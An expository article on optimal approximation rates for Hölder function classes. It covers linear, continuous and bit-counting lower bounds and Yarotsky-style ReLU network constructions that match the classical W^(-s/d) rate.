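# Optimal error rates for approximating Hölder functions, and their use as a benchmark for neural networks

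## What is a Hölder class, and how well does a simple grid approximate it?

Approximation theory studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. A computer stores a function as a finite list of numbers, such as its values at grid points or the coefficients of a polynomial, and a longer list generally gives a smaller error. How fast the error falls depends on how rough the function is. A Hölder class, named after the German mathematician Otto Hölder, contains all functions that are no rougher than a given degree, and mathematicians have long known how the error depends on the length of the list for these classes. A neural network is also a function stored as a list of numbers, its weights. Since about 2017, researchers have used Hölder classes as a benchmark for network designs, comparing a network's rate of error decay with the best rate that the classical theory allows.

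### Error, worst case and rate

The target f is the function to be approximated. It takes a point x in the unit cube [0,1]^d, meaning d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a single number. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) describes an approximation method with W parameters as two maps. The first turns f into a list of W numbers, and the second turns that list into a function f_W. For example, the first map can tabulate f at W points, and the second can set f_W(x) to the tabulated value at the point nearest x.

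The error is the greatest gap between the two functions at any input:

max over x of |f(x) − f_W(x)|.

Mathematicians call this the sup-norm or uniform error. It is stricter than the other common measure, the average squared error. If f_W matches f except that it misses a spike of height 1 and width one millionth, the sup-norm error is 1, while the average squared error is close to zero.

Every method does well on some functions; a table is exact for constants. A fair comparison therefore fixes a class F of functions and takes the largest error over the class. In symbols, the worst-case error is

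sup over f in F of [ min over lists of W numbers of max over x of |f(x) − f_W(x)| ].

The user must fix the method, such as the grid and the kind of polynomial, before seeing the target function, and then picks the best W parameters for it. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, use this order in their definition and call the power of W at which the worst-case error shrinks the approximation rate. The rate is p if the error is at most a constant times W^(-p). Halving the error takes 2^(1/p) times as many parameters, which is twice as many for p = 1, four times as many for p = 1/2, and 1,024 times as many for p = 1/10.

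No error rate holds for all continuous functions. Neural networks with enough parameters can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) point out in *Neural Network Approximation* that polynomials, splines and wavelets can too, so this property does not distinguish the methods. It also gives no bound on the number of parameters W needed for a given error. However fine the grid, a continuous function can swing between −1 and 1 between two neighbouring grid points, and a table then has an error of at least 1. Limiting how fast the function may change rules out such cases.

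### The Hölder ball

For smoothness s between 0 and 1 (1 included), a function f belongs to the Hölder ball if its values lie between −1 and 1 and if, for every two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^s.

Here |x − y| is the largest difference in any one coordinate, as in Nagler (2026), *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*. The Hölder class of smoothness s allows any constant in front of the right-hand side, while the ball fixes that constant, here at 1.

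With s = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition, which means the output never changes by more than the input does. A smaller s makes the condition weaker. If two inputs are 0.0001 apart, their outputs can differ by at most 0.0001 when s = 1, but by up to 0.01 when s = 1/2.

For s = 1/2 and one input variable, the function √x is in the ball because, when x > y, (√x − √y)² ≤ (√x − √y)(√x + √y) = x − y. The fourth root of x is outside the ball. Between 0 and 0.0001 it increases by 0.1, ten times the permitted 0.01. The ratio of the increase to the permitted amount grows without limit closer to 0, so no larger constant would be enough.

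Only constant functions satisfy the same inequality with an exponent s above 1, because going from x to y in m equal steps changes the function by at most m · (|x − y|/m)^s, which tends to 0 as m grows. Higher smoothness is therefore defined using derivatives. Let s = k + α, where k is a whole number and α is greater than 0 and at most 1, so s = 1.5 gives k = 1 and α = 0.5, and s = 2 gives k = 1 and α = 1. A function belongs to the Hölder ball of smoothness s if its partial derivatives up to order k are continuous and lie between −1 and 1, and those of order k satisfy the inequality above with exponent α. At s = 2, the first derivatives must be Lipschitz, but a second derivative need not exist everywhere. For example, ½(x − ½)|x − ½| is in this ball, since its derivative is |x − ½|. The function |x − ½| is not, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = ½.

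What makes the definition useful is its consequence for Taylor polynomials, the polynomials that copy a function's value and derivatives at one point a. In one variable, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + … + f^(k)(ξ)(x − a)^k / k!

for some point ξ between a and x, where f^(k) is the k-th derivative. Replacing f^(k)(ξ) by f^(k)(a) in the last term turns the right-hand side into the Taylor polynomial T_a of degree k. The two derivatives differ by at most h^α, where h = |x − a|, so the replacement costs at most h^α · h^k / k! = h^s / k!. In d variables the same argument along the straight line from a to x gives

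|f(x) − T_a(x)| ≤ (d^k / k!) · h^s.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove this bound for Euclidean distance, which adds a factor of at most √d. For s up to 1, the polynomial is the constant f(a), so the bound is the Hölder condition itself. The same inequality therefore covers every s, and it is the only one the grid scheme needs.

### Cells, polynomials and the classical rate

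The grid method cuts each side of the cube into K equal parts, which gives K^d cells with sides of length 1/K. For each cell, it stores the coefficients of the Taylor polynomial T_a at the cell's centre a, whose degree k is the largest whole number below s. To evaluate the approximation at a point x, it finds the cell that contains x, looks up the coefficients, and computes the polynomial at x.

No point of a cell is further than 1/(2K) from the centre in any coordinate. Putting h = 1/(2K) into the Taylor bound gives

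error ≤ (d^k / k!) · (2K)^(-s),

a constant times K^(-s). As for the cost, a polynomial of degree k in d variables has "d + k choose k" coefficients: 1 for k = 0, d + 1 for k = 1, and so on. That number stays the same however fine the grid becomes, so W is a constant times K^d, and K is a constant times W^(1/d). Substituting this for K yields

worst-case error ≤ C · W^(-s/d),

with a constant C that depends on s and d only. This is the classical rate. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk run the count the other way round: an error of ε calls for cells with sides of about ε^(1/s), hence for about ε^(-d/s) coefficients.

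The degree of the polynomials limits how much the target's smoothness can improve the error rate. With only a constant in each cell, smoothness beyond s = 1 doesn't help. DeVore (1998), in *Nonlinear approximation*, states that for one variable and equal cells, if the error of the best constants falls faster than 1/K, the target is itself a constant function. For example, f(x) = x is very smooth, but it changes by 1/K across each cell, so any constant is off by at least 1/(2K) somewhere in the cell. With polynomials of degree k, the rate improves with smoothness up to s = k + 1 and no further.

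DeVore also describes a converse for s up to 1. If constants on K equal cells approximate a function with an error of order K^(-s) for every K, then the function must satisfy a Hölder condition with exponent s. In this setting, the Hölder class therefore contains exactly the functions for which the grid achieves this rate.

A grid that adapts to the target can do better on particular functions. For example, √x is steep near 0 and flatter elsewhere. With K equal cells, the error on the first cell is 1/(2√K), so an error of 0.01 takes 2,500 cells. DeVore instead places the breakpoints at (j/K)^2 for j = 0, 1, …, K, so that the function rises by 1/K in every cell. The error is then 1/(2K), and 50 cells suffice. Adapting the grid does not improve the worst-case rate, because the same Hölder ball contains functions that are as rough everywhere as √x is at 0, and these have no flatter regions where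 larger cells would suffice.

### What the rate costs in numbers

Suppose f is Lipschitz with constant 1 and we want an error of at most 0.01 at every input. If each cell stores the value of f at its centre, the error is at most 1/(2K), so K = 50 cells per side are enough. The grid then stores 50 numbers for d = 1, 50² = 2,500 for d = 2, and 50^10, or about 10^17, for d = 10. At four bytes per number, the grid for d = 10 would take about 390 petabytes.

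Ignoring constants, the count is ε^(-d/s), so raising the smoothness from s = 1 to s = 2 reduces it from 100^d to 10^d at ε = 0.01. For d = 10, that is a drop from 10^20 to 10^10, and halving the error multiplies W by 32 instead of 1,024. These figures are only a guide, as the counts with the constants included show. The scheme stores one number per cell for s = 1, while for s = 2 it stores the d + 1 coefficients of a linear polynomial, and K comes from the Taylor bound above.

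| Dimension d | Numbers stored, s = 1 | Numbers stored, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 192 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 2,916 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^13 |

In ten dimensions, smoothness 2 reduces the number of parameters by a factor of about 8,000 at this accuracy, far less than the 10^10 that the exponents alone suggest. The choice of distance also affects the number of cells, though not the rate. If the Lipschitz condition uses straight-line distance, a corner of a ten-dimensional cell is √10 times further from the centre than it is in the largest-coordinate distance, and the number of cells needed rises from 10^17 to about 10^22. An approximation rate describes how the number of parameters grows as the required accuracy increases, and it can be a poor predictor of the number needed at any one accuracy.

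The growth down the columns is the curse of dimensionality. For a fixed smoothness and accuracy, the number of parameters rises exponentially with the number of input variables. Smoothness can offset this in principle, since the rate depends only on the ratio s/d. A function of ten variables with s = 10 has the same rate, 1, as a Lipschitz function of one variable. But the constants are much larger in the ten-variable case. Each cell needs a polynomial of degree 9, which has 92,378 coefficients, and the Taylor bound requires two cells per side to reach an error of 0.01. The total is about 95 million parameters, compared with 50 in the one-variable case.

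Petersen and Zech note that the exponential dependence on d is unavoidable for classical smoothness classes such as the Hölder ball, though proving this requires some care about what counts as an approximation method. The rate can be different for targets with additional structure. For example, they show that if a function of many variables is a composition of functions of a few variables each, the rate depends on the number of variables in each of those functions rather than on d.

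### Splines, wavelets and the size of a number

The piecewise Taylor scheme is crude, and its approximation jumps at the borders between cells. Splines are piecewise polynomials whose pieces join smoothly. According to DeVore, their theory in one variable is the same as for unconnected pieces, including the rate. A wavelet approximation is a weighted sum of wavelets, which are small wave-shaped functions, each confined to one place and one scale. DeVore judges that keeping all the wavelets down to a certain scale offers "little, if any, advantage" over splines. Truncated Fourier series also have the same rate, up to a logarithm. For the related Sobolev classes, which limit the average squared size of the derivatives instead of their maximum, Mao and Xu record the exponent s/d for both global polynomials and finite elements (the piecewise polynomials used in engineering software), with the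 error measured as an average square. This agreement across such different methods makes W^(-s/d) a natural benchmark.

A real number has unlimited digits, so a method that could use all of them would need hardly any parameters. As an extreme case, Mao and Xu give the formula θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. It has only three parameters, but suitable values bring it arbitrarily close to any continuous function on [0,1]. It can't be used on a real computer because the parameters would need enormous precision. The grid does not need such precision. In the Lipschitz example, rounding every stored value to three decimal places adds at most 0.0005 to the error, and in general the number of digits per coefficient needs to grow only like the logarithm of K. Two methods with the same W may therefore hold very different amounts of information, and this possibility becomes important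 with neural networks.

### Neural networks as approximation methods

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer takes x as input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs from the last layer of units, with no ReLU applied.

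The depth L is the number of layers between input and output, and the width N is the number of units in the widest of them. The parameters are all the weights and biases together. In a network with d inputs, one output and N units in each of L layers, where every unit connects to the whole preceding layer, DeVore and colleagues count

W = (d + 1)N + N(N + 1)(L − 1) + N + 1,

which is roughly N²L once the network is deep. With d = 10, N = 100 and L = 3 it comes to 21,401.

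Since max(z, 0) consists of two straight pieces, the output of a ReLU network is a continuous function made of flat pieces. The smallest useful example, which Petersen and Zech use as a building block, has a single layer of two units:

max(2x, 0) − max(4x − 2, 0).

On the interval from 0 to 1, the tent function rises in a straight line to 1 at x = ½ and falls in a straight line back to 0. A sum of many narrow tents, each with its own height, can follow a function's values from grid point to grid point, so neural networks can imitate the grid scheme, at least for functions of low smoothness.

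To treat networks as an approximation method in the sense defined earlier, we fix the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections, and let the weights depend on the target. The worst-case error then refers to the best weights for each f in the Hölder ball. In practice, engineers find weights by training, which adjusts them step by step to fit a finite set of examples. DeVore and colleagues distinguish approximation theory, which assumes full access to f, from training, which has only data about f. A bound on the approximation error therefore guarantees that a good network of a given size exists, but not that training would find it.

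## Why can no method guarantee a smaller error with the same number of parameters?

The grid scheme achieves a worst-case error of order W^(-s/d) on the Hölder ball with W parameters. Proving that no method does better requires first defining what counts as a method. Approximation theory has three classical definitions. The first allows only weighted sums of functions chosen in advance, the second allows any method whose parameters depend continuously on the target, and the third limits the number of bits used to store the parameters. All three give the exponent s/d on the Hölder ball.

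### A single number can encode any function

With unlimited digits, one parameter is enough, instead of the three in the cosine formula. In the Lipschitz example with one input variable, the grid reaches an error of 0.01 with 50 values between −1 and 1. Rescaling each value and rounding it to a whole number from 000 to 999 adds about 0.001 to the error. Writing these 50 three-digit groups one after another behind a decimal point gives a single number with 150 decimal places, from which we can read off the whole table.

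A tiny change to such a code can change the approximation almost everywhere. For example, a function that stays close to −1 everywhere can have the code 001 followed by 49 groups of 000. Subtracting 10^(-150) turns the code into 000 followed by 49 groups of 999, and the approximation jumps from −1 to 1 in 49 of the 50 cells. DeVore and colleagues consider one-parameter families of this kind useless for numerical work, because a small change in the parameter generally causes a large change in the output.

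DeVore describes a version that covers all accuracies at once. The Hölder ball contains a sequence of functions f_1, f_2, f_3, … that comes arbitrarily close to every function in the ball. The approximation with parameter t is f_j when t equals the whole number j, and it moves in a straight line from f_j to f_(j+1) as t goes from j to j + 1. This family has one parameter, and its worst-case error is zero. The approximation depends continuously on t, but a small change in the target can move t from 12 to 12 million, because two almost identical targets may have their best matches far apart in the sequence.

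### The bump construction

The lower bounds all use the same family of test functions. Cut the cube into K^d cells as before, with centres a_1, a_2, and so on, and put on each cell a bump that is highest at the centre and zero on the border. For s up to 1, a suitable bump is

ψ_j(x) = ½ K^(-s) · max(1 − 2K|x − a_j|, 0)^s.

With s = 1 and two input variables, this is a pyramid of height 1/(2K) whose sides have slope 1. Now multiply each bump by a coefficient c_j between −1 and 1 and add them up:

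f_c = c_1 ψ_1 + c_2 ψ_2 + c_3 ψ_3 + …

Every function f_c lies in the Hölder ball. To check this, note that ψ_j(x) equals 2^(s−1) · u^s, where u is the distance from x to the border of its cell. For two points in the same cell, the Hölder condition follows from |u^s − v^s| ≤ |u − v|^s. For points x and y in different cells, at distances u and v from the borders of their cells, the straight line from x to y covers at least u before it leaves the first cell and at least v after it enters the last one, so u + v ≤ |x − y|. Therefore

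|f_c(x) − f_c(y)| ≤ 2^(s−1) (u^s + v^s) ≤ (u + v)^s ≤ |x − y|^s.

For s above 1, the bumps must be smooth. Each bump is a copy of one smooth function that vanishes near the border of the unit cube, shrunk by a factor K in every direction and multiplied by K^(-s). Together, these two steps multiply derivatives of order m by K^(m-s), which is at most 1 for every order below s. In the Hölder condition for the highest derivatives, shrinking contributes a factor K^s, which K^(-s) cancels exactly. After the bumps are multiplied by a small constant, all the sums f_c again lie in the ball. The bumps then have height b · K^(-s), where b depends only on s and d, and b = ½ for s up to 1.

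A function in the ball can therefore go up or down by bK^(-s) independently in each of K^d places. A method with a smaller error has to get the direction right in every place.

### Linear methods

A linear method fixes W basis functions before seeing the target and approximates the target by a weighted sum of them. Polynomials, splines on a fixed grid and truncated Fourier series all work this way. The Kolmogorov width of a class is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of W basis functions can achieve:

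min over sets of W basis functions of [ sup over f in F of min over weights of max over x of |f(x) − v(x)| ],

where v is the weighted sum. Pinkus (1985), in *n-Widths of Sobolev Spaces in L^p*, traces the idea to a 1936 paper by Andrey Kolmogorov. The linear width has the additional condition that the weights must themselves depend linearly on the target, so it is never smaller than the Kolmogorov width.

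The bumps give a lower bound with nothing more than linear algebra. Choose K so that there are more cells than basis functions, K^d > W. For each weighted sum v, write down its values at the K^d cell centres. These lists of values fill at most W of the K^d available dimensions, so there are numbers λ_1, λ_2, …, not all zero, such that

λ_1 v(a_1) + λ_2 v(a_2) + … = 0 for every weighted sum v.

Let f be the sum of bumps whose coefficient is 1 in the cells where λ_j is positive or zero and −1 in the others. Then λ_j f(a_j) = |λ_j| · bK^(-s), and so

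λ_1 (f(a_1) − v(a_1)) + λ_2 (f(a_2) − v(a_2)) + … = (|λ_1| + |λ_2| + …) · bK^(-s).

Every v differs from f by at least bK^(-s) at some centre, because otherwise the left side would be smaller than the right side. In the simplest case, the only basis function is a constant and there are two cells. The target f goes up in one cell and down in the other, so no constant is close to both the peak and the trough.

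The smallest K with K^d > W is at most 2W^(1/d), so the Kolmogorov width is at least b · 2^(-s) · W^(-s/d). The grid scheme is a linear method with an error of the same order. For s = 1 the constants also agree, because the error is at least 1/(2K) with fewer than K^d basis functions and exactly 1/(2K) with a grid of K^d constants. In the ten-dimensional example, no linear method with fewer than 50^10 parameters has a worst-case error below 0.01.

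Pinkus recounts that Vladimir Tikhomirov found the exact widths in 1969 for functions of one variable with a bounded r-th derivative. Splines of degree r − 1 form an optimal basis, and the linear and Kolmogorov widths are equal. In *Constrained Kolmogorov widths*, DeVore, Petrova and colleagues (2026) give the rate n^(-s) for the Hölder ball in one variable, where s is at most 1 and n is the number of basis functions. The constants do not depend on s.

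No linear space has a better rate than splines on the Hölder ball, but this is not true of every class. Some classes limit an average of the derivatives but not their maximum, so a function may have a few steep places. For certain classes of this type, DeVore reports, Boris Kashin discovered in 1977 that some linear spaces have a better rate than splines. Mathematicians know these spaces only through random constructions, and even these spaces do not achieve a rate above s in one variable.

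The linear rule excludes many methods people use in practice. A grid whose breakpoints depend on the target, like the one for √x, is not a linear method. Neither is a neural network, since representing the sum of two networks' outputs generally requires a larger network.

### Continuous weight assignment

*Optimal nonlinear approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989) introduced a more general rule, which admits every method whose maps from targets to parameters and from parameters back to functions are both continuous. Continuity of the first map, called continuous weight assignment, means that a small change in the target changes the parameters only a little. The smallest worst-case error under this rule is called the manifold width. The grid scheme satisfies the rule, because two functions in the Hölder ball that are uniformly close also have close derivatives. According to *Optimal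 Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), the topologist Pavel Alexandroff had defined a nonlinear width earlier.

The proof of the lower bound relies on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology, which Karol Borsuk published in 1933. If a continuous map assigns W numbers to each point on the surface of a ball in W + 1 or more dimensions, then it assigns the same W numbers to some pair of opposite points. For example, with W = 2, at every moment two opposite places on Earth have the same temperature and air pressure.

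For W = 1 the proof is short. Let a(c) be the number assigned to the point c, and let D(c) = a(c) − a(−c). Along a path from a point to its opposite, D changes continuously from some value to its negative, so D is zero somewhere on the path, and there a(c) = a(−c). The same result holds for larger W, but the proof needs more advanced tools.

To apply the theorem, choose K so that K^d is at least W + 1. Consider all lists of K^d coefficients between −1 and 1 in which at least one coefficient is exactly 1 or −1. These lists form the surface of a cube in K^d dimensions, which is a sphere for the purposes of topology. Changing the coefficients slightly changes f_c slightly, and a continuous assignment then changes the W parameters slightly. So the map from coefficients to parameters is continuous, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem there is a list c for which

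f_c and f_(−c) = −f_c receive the same W parameters.

Since the parameters are the same, the method returns the same approximation g for both functions. At the centre of a cell with coefficient 1 or −1, the two functions have the values bK^(-s) and −bK^(-s). The number that g takes there is at least bK^(-s) away from one of them. The worst-case error is therefore at least bK^(-s), and with the smallest possible K it is at least

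b · 2^(-s) · W^(-s/d).

This bound is the same as the one for linear methods, including the constant. For s = 1, a grid of K^d constants is therefore exactly optimal among all methods with continuous weight assignment. A neural network with continuous weight assignment needs at least 50^10 weights to achieve an error below 0.01 on all Lipschitz functions of ten variables.

The proof used the continuity of the assignment but assumed nothing about the map from parameters to functions. Requiring that map to be continuous too generally makes little difference. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich showed in *How many continuous measurements are needed to learn a vector?* (2024) that replacing a discontinuous reconstruction by a continuous one at most doubles the error. The continuity of the assignment rules out the curve through f_1, f_2, f_3, ….

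### Average error

In the function f_c that the theorem supplies, one coefficient may be 1 while all the others are close to zero. This is enough for the lower bound on the uniform error, but a single bump among K^d would contribute little to an average over all inputs. It therefore seems possible that methods have a better rate when the error is an average, as it usually is in neural network training.

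Siegel (2024), in *Sharp lower bounds on the manifold widths of Sobolev and Besov spaces*, proves that the lower bound W^(-s/d) also holds for an average error. Earlier proofs relied on the Bernstein width, the radius of the largest ball that fits into a (W + 1)-dimensional slice of the class. Siegel shows that for classes of Hölder type and an average error, this width falls at least as fast as W^(-s/d − 1/2), so it is too small to prove the bound.

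Siegel's proof makes many bumps large at the same time. It uses at least 2W cells and a (W + 1)-dimensional space of coefficient lists in which every nonzero list has at most W zeros. A randomly chosen space has this property with probability 1. At least half of the coefficients in each list on the unit sphere of this space are therefore nonzero. Because the sphere is closed and bounded, there is a single threshold t > 0 such that at least half of the coefficients in each of these lists have size t or more. Dividing all coefficients by t and cutting them off at 1 and −1 makes at least half of them exactly 1 or −1. The new list still depends continuously on the old one, and opposite points on the sphere still give opposite lists, so the Borsuk–Ulam theorem again supplies f and −f with the same parameters. This time f has bumps of full height on at least half of the cells, so its average size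 is a constant times K^(-s), and so is the average error.

The result holds for every Sobolev and Besov ball that is compact in the chosen error measure. The manifold width of these balls is of order W^(-s/d), whether the error is a maximum, an average or an average square. Besov spaces are a finer scale of smoothness classes that includes the Hölder classes of non-integer smoothness.

### Counting bits

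Another limit comes from counting the bits a method stores, and it holds however the method chooses its parameters. A method that stores its result in B bits has at most 2^B different outputs. The metric entropy of a class at accuracy ε is the smallest number of bits needed to approximate every function in the class with an error of at most ε, so a method that guarantees this error for the whole class must store at least that many bits. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, developed the theory and worked out the entropy of smooth function classes.

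The lower bound uses functions in which every bump has the coefficient 1 or −1. The Hölder ball contains 2^(K^d) of these functions, one for each pattern of signs. Two different patterns disagree in some cell, and at the centre of that cell the two functions differ by 2bK^(-s), so no single output is closer than bK^(-s) to both. A method with a worst-case error below bK^(-s) therefore needs a separate output for each pattern, and distinguishing these outputs takes at least K^d bits. For an error of ε, this is about (b/ε)^(d/s) bits.

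Writing out the grid's coefficients one by one takes about log(1/ε) times too many bits to match the lower bound. Values in neighbouring cells are close, so storing the differences takes fewer bits. For a Lipschitz function of one variable and 100 cells, with the value at each centre rounded to a multiple of 0.01, the rounded value changes by −0.01, 0 or 0.01 from one cell to the next. The first value takes 8 bits, and the 99 changes, with three possibilities each, take 157 bits in total. This gives 165 bits for an error of 0.01, compared with about 500 bits in the 150-digit code. The bumps show that at least 49 bits are necessary. For general s and d, the polynomial in one cell predicts the polynomial in the next one well enough that each coefficient needs only a bounded number of bits, and the metric entropy of the Hölder ball is of order ε^(-d/s).

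Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 for Lipschitz functions in ten dimensions takes at least 49^10 bits, or about 8 × 10^16. That is 10 petabytes, compared with 390 for the plain grid at four bytes per value. The limit applies to splines, neural networks and any compression program, whether or not the parameters change continuously with the target. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, at least 2.5 × 10^15 parameters are necessary. If a method uses W parameters and the number of digits in each grows only like log W, the error is at least of order (W log W)^(-s/d), which improves on the classical rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

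### Must the parameters depend continuously on the target?

People who fit models in practice do not try to make the parameters depend continuously on the target. Training starts from random weights and ends at one of many possible solutions, and a slightly different target may lead to a completely different solution. Ordinary algorithms also make yes-or-no decisions. Krieg and colleagues regard such decisions as natural and show how much these decisions can change the count.

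Krieg and colleagues study how many measurements it takes to learn a list of m unknown numbers. Each measurement is a continuous function of the list, and the choice of the next measurement may depend on earlier results. They treat the list as a point in m-dimensional space, cut the space into small pieces and give each piece one of m + 1 colours, so that pieces of the same colour never touch. The first measurement is the distance from the point to the nearest piece in half of the colours. If it is zero, the point lies in one of these pieces or on the border of one. Repeated halving finds the colour, and a last measurement, which takes different values on different pieces of that colour, finds the piece. This takes log₂(m) + 1 measurements, with the logarithm rounded up, or 58 for the 50^10 grid values of the ten-dimensional example. With randomness, one measurement is enough, apart from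 a small probability of failure.

The halving procedure is close to the best possible. Ullrich (2026), in *A Borsuk-Ulam theorem for adaptive continuous measurements*, proves that at least log₂(m + 1) measurements, again rounded up, are necessary, which gives 57 in the example. The main idea of the proof came from the AI model Claude Fable 5. With fewer measurements, there are always two opposite points on the sphere that give identical results. For the bumps, this means the error with n measurements of this kind falls like 2^(-ns/d) and no faster.

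The 58 numbers would still take about 10 petabytes to store. The first 57 measurements answer yes-or-no questions, so the last one has to hold practically all of the 8 × 10^16 bits. Krieg and colleagues themselves call the exponential gain unrealistic and conclude that the class of all continuous measurements is too general.

Continuity can also be too weak a condition, because a continuous map may be so steep that a tiny rounding error ruins the result. Every numerical method must tolerate noise in the description of the target and rounding of the parameters. Cohen and colleagues therefore require both maps to be Lipschitz with a constant γ, which means that neither map may enlarge a difference by more than the factor γ. The smallest worst-case error under this condition is the stable manifold width. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this width falls like W^(-r), then the best error with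 W bits must fall at least as fast. Plain manifold widths have no such general link to the number of bits.

When the error is an average square, Cohen and colleagues also show the reverse. If n bits are enough for an error ε, then 26n parameters are enough for an error of 3ε, with maps that enlarge differences by at most a factor of 2. Their proof represents each of the 2^n functions that the n bits can describe by a list of 26n numbers, so that the distances between the lists match the distances between the functions up to a factor of 2. It then extends both maps to all functions and all lists. DeVore and colleagues note that the proof does not give a practical algorithm. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) notes that, for nonlinear widths in general, the best assignment may be infeasible to compute even when it is stable.

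For the Hölder ball with s up to 1, requiring stability does not worsen the optimal rate. Changing the target by δ changes the stored grid values by at most δ, and changing the stored values by δ changes the output by at most δ, so the grid satisfies the stability condition with γ = 1. It also achieves the best rate possible under the continuity requirement.

There is also an answer to the objection that nobody assigns weights continuously. The answer leaves the assignment completely free and asks only that the output should not be too sensitive to the weights. *Lipschitz widths* (2021) studies this condition. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1, and changing each of them by at most δ changes the output by at most γδ. Then it is possible to round each weight to one of about γ/ε equally spaced values while adding at most ε to the error. The rounded weights take W · log₂(γ/ε) bits. If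 the original error was ε, the rounded method has an error of at most 2ε, and it must use at least as many bits as the metric entropy requires for that accuracy:

W · log₂(γ/ε) ≥ a constant times ε^(-d/s).

*Limitations on approximation by deep and shallow neural networks* (2022) contains a general inequality of this form. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 24^10, or about 6.3 × 10^13 bits.

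| Sensitivity γ | Smallest number of weights that the bound permits | Binary digits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 27 |
| 2^W | 8 million | 8 million |

A thousandfold increase in sensitivity reduces the number of weights by little more than a third. A large reduction requires a sensitivity that grows exponentially with W, and then each weight needs about as many digits as there are weights. This makes the left side of the inequality of order W², so the error can fall no faster than W^(-2s/d), which doubles the exponent. *Lipschitz widths* proves that methods with this sensitivity reach that rate. For ReLU networks, a bound based on the VC dimension, which measures how many sign patterns a network can produce, gives the same exponent without assuming anything about the size or precision of the weights.

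## How do ReLU networks match the classical rate?

The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, while the grid scheme uses polynomials in its cells. For Lipschitz functions of one variable this mismatch does no harm. A single layer of 50 units can join the target's values at 51 equally spaced points by straight lines:

b + w_0 · max(x, 0) + w_1 · max(x − 1/50, 0) + … + w_49 · max(x − 49/50, 0).

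Each unit changes the slope at one grid point. The error is at most 1/(2 · 50) = 0.01, the same bound as for a grid of 50 constants. Above smoothness 2, however, straight lines no longer give the best rate. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how a deep ReLU network with few units can multiply numbers to high accuracy and so evaluate polynomials.

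### Squares from sawtooths

The construction repeatedly applies the tent function g, built from two ReLU units, to its own output. As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) traces a full tent, and it traces another as x goes from ½ to 1. Each further application adds a layer and doubles the number of teeth, so r applications give a sawtooth g_r with 2^(r−1) teeth and 2^r straight pieces.

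The sawtooth is useful because of a property of parabolas. A straight line that joins two points of the curve x², at x = a and x = b, lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). The gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is (b − a)²/4, and this number depends only on the length of the interval. Let q_r be the function that joins the points of x² at all multiples of 2^(-r) by straight lines, so that q_0(x) = x. Going from q_(r−1) to q_r adds a breakpoint in the middle of each interval and lowers the function there by 4^(-r), the same amount in every interval. At the old breakpoints nothing changes. The correction is therefore the sawtooth g_r divided by 4^r, and

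q_r(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_r(x)/4^r.

The largest remaining error on intervals of length 2^(-r) is 2^(-2r-2), which is about 0.00024 for r = 5. At x = 0.3, the five sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The running total starts at 0.3 and becomes 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375, 0.090625 and finally 0.090234, compared with the exact square of 0.09.

A network needs three units per layer for this. Two compute the next sawtooth, and one carries the running total forward. The total is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

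| Compositions r | Straight pieces | Error | Units in r layers | Units in a single layer with as many pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0625 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00024 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.4 × 10^(-7) | 30 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 2.3 × 10^(-10) | 45 | 32,768 |

### From squares to Taylor polynomials

A product is a difference of two squares:

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)².

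Petersen and Zech use this form, while Yarotsky's original has three squares, (x + y)², x² and y². For x and y between −1 and 1, the network first computes |x + y|/2 and |x − y|/2, using two units for each, and then applies q_r to both. Since q_r is never below the true square, both errors are nonnegative, and the error of the product, which is their difference, is again at most 2^(-2r-2) in absolute value. With r = 5, the network returns 0.26992 for 0.9 × 0.3 instead of 0.27. If one of the factors is zero, the two absolute values are equal and the output is exactly zero.

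A ReLU network approximates longer products by repeated multiplication. For a product of m factors between −1 and 1, the error is at most about m times the error of one multiplication. Petersen and Zech arrange the multiplications as a binary tree, so that x^8 takes three rounds instead of seven.

With these parts a network can evaluate the Taylor polynomial at every grid point. It still has to combine them, because the polynomials of two neighbouring cells disagree at the border and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Yarotsky blends them with weights. In one variable, the weight of a grid point is 1 up to a distance of 1/(3K) and 0 beyond 2/(3K), with a straight line in between. In d variables the weight is the product of d such functions, one for each coordinate. At every input the weights of all (K + 1)^d grid points add up to 1. The approximation is

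φ_1 T_1 + φ_2 T_2 + φ_3 T_3 + …,

where φ_j is the weight of grid point j and T_j is the Taylor polynomial there. Its error at x is a weighted average of the errors of the nearby polynomials, so it is at most (d^k/k!) · K^(-s), by the same Taylor bound as for the grid.

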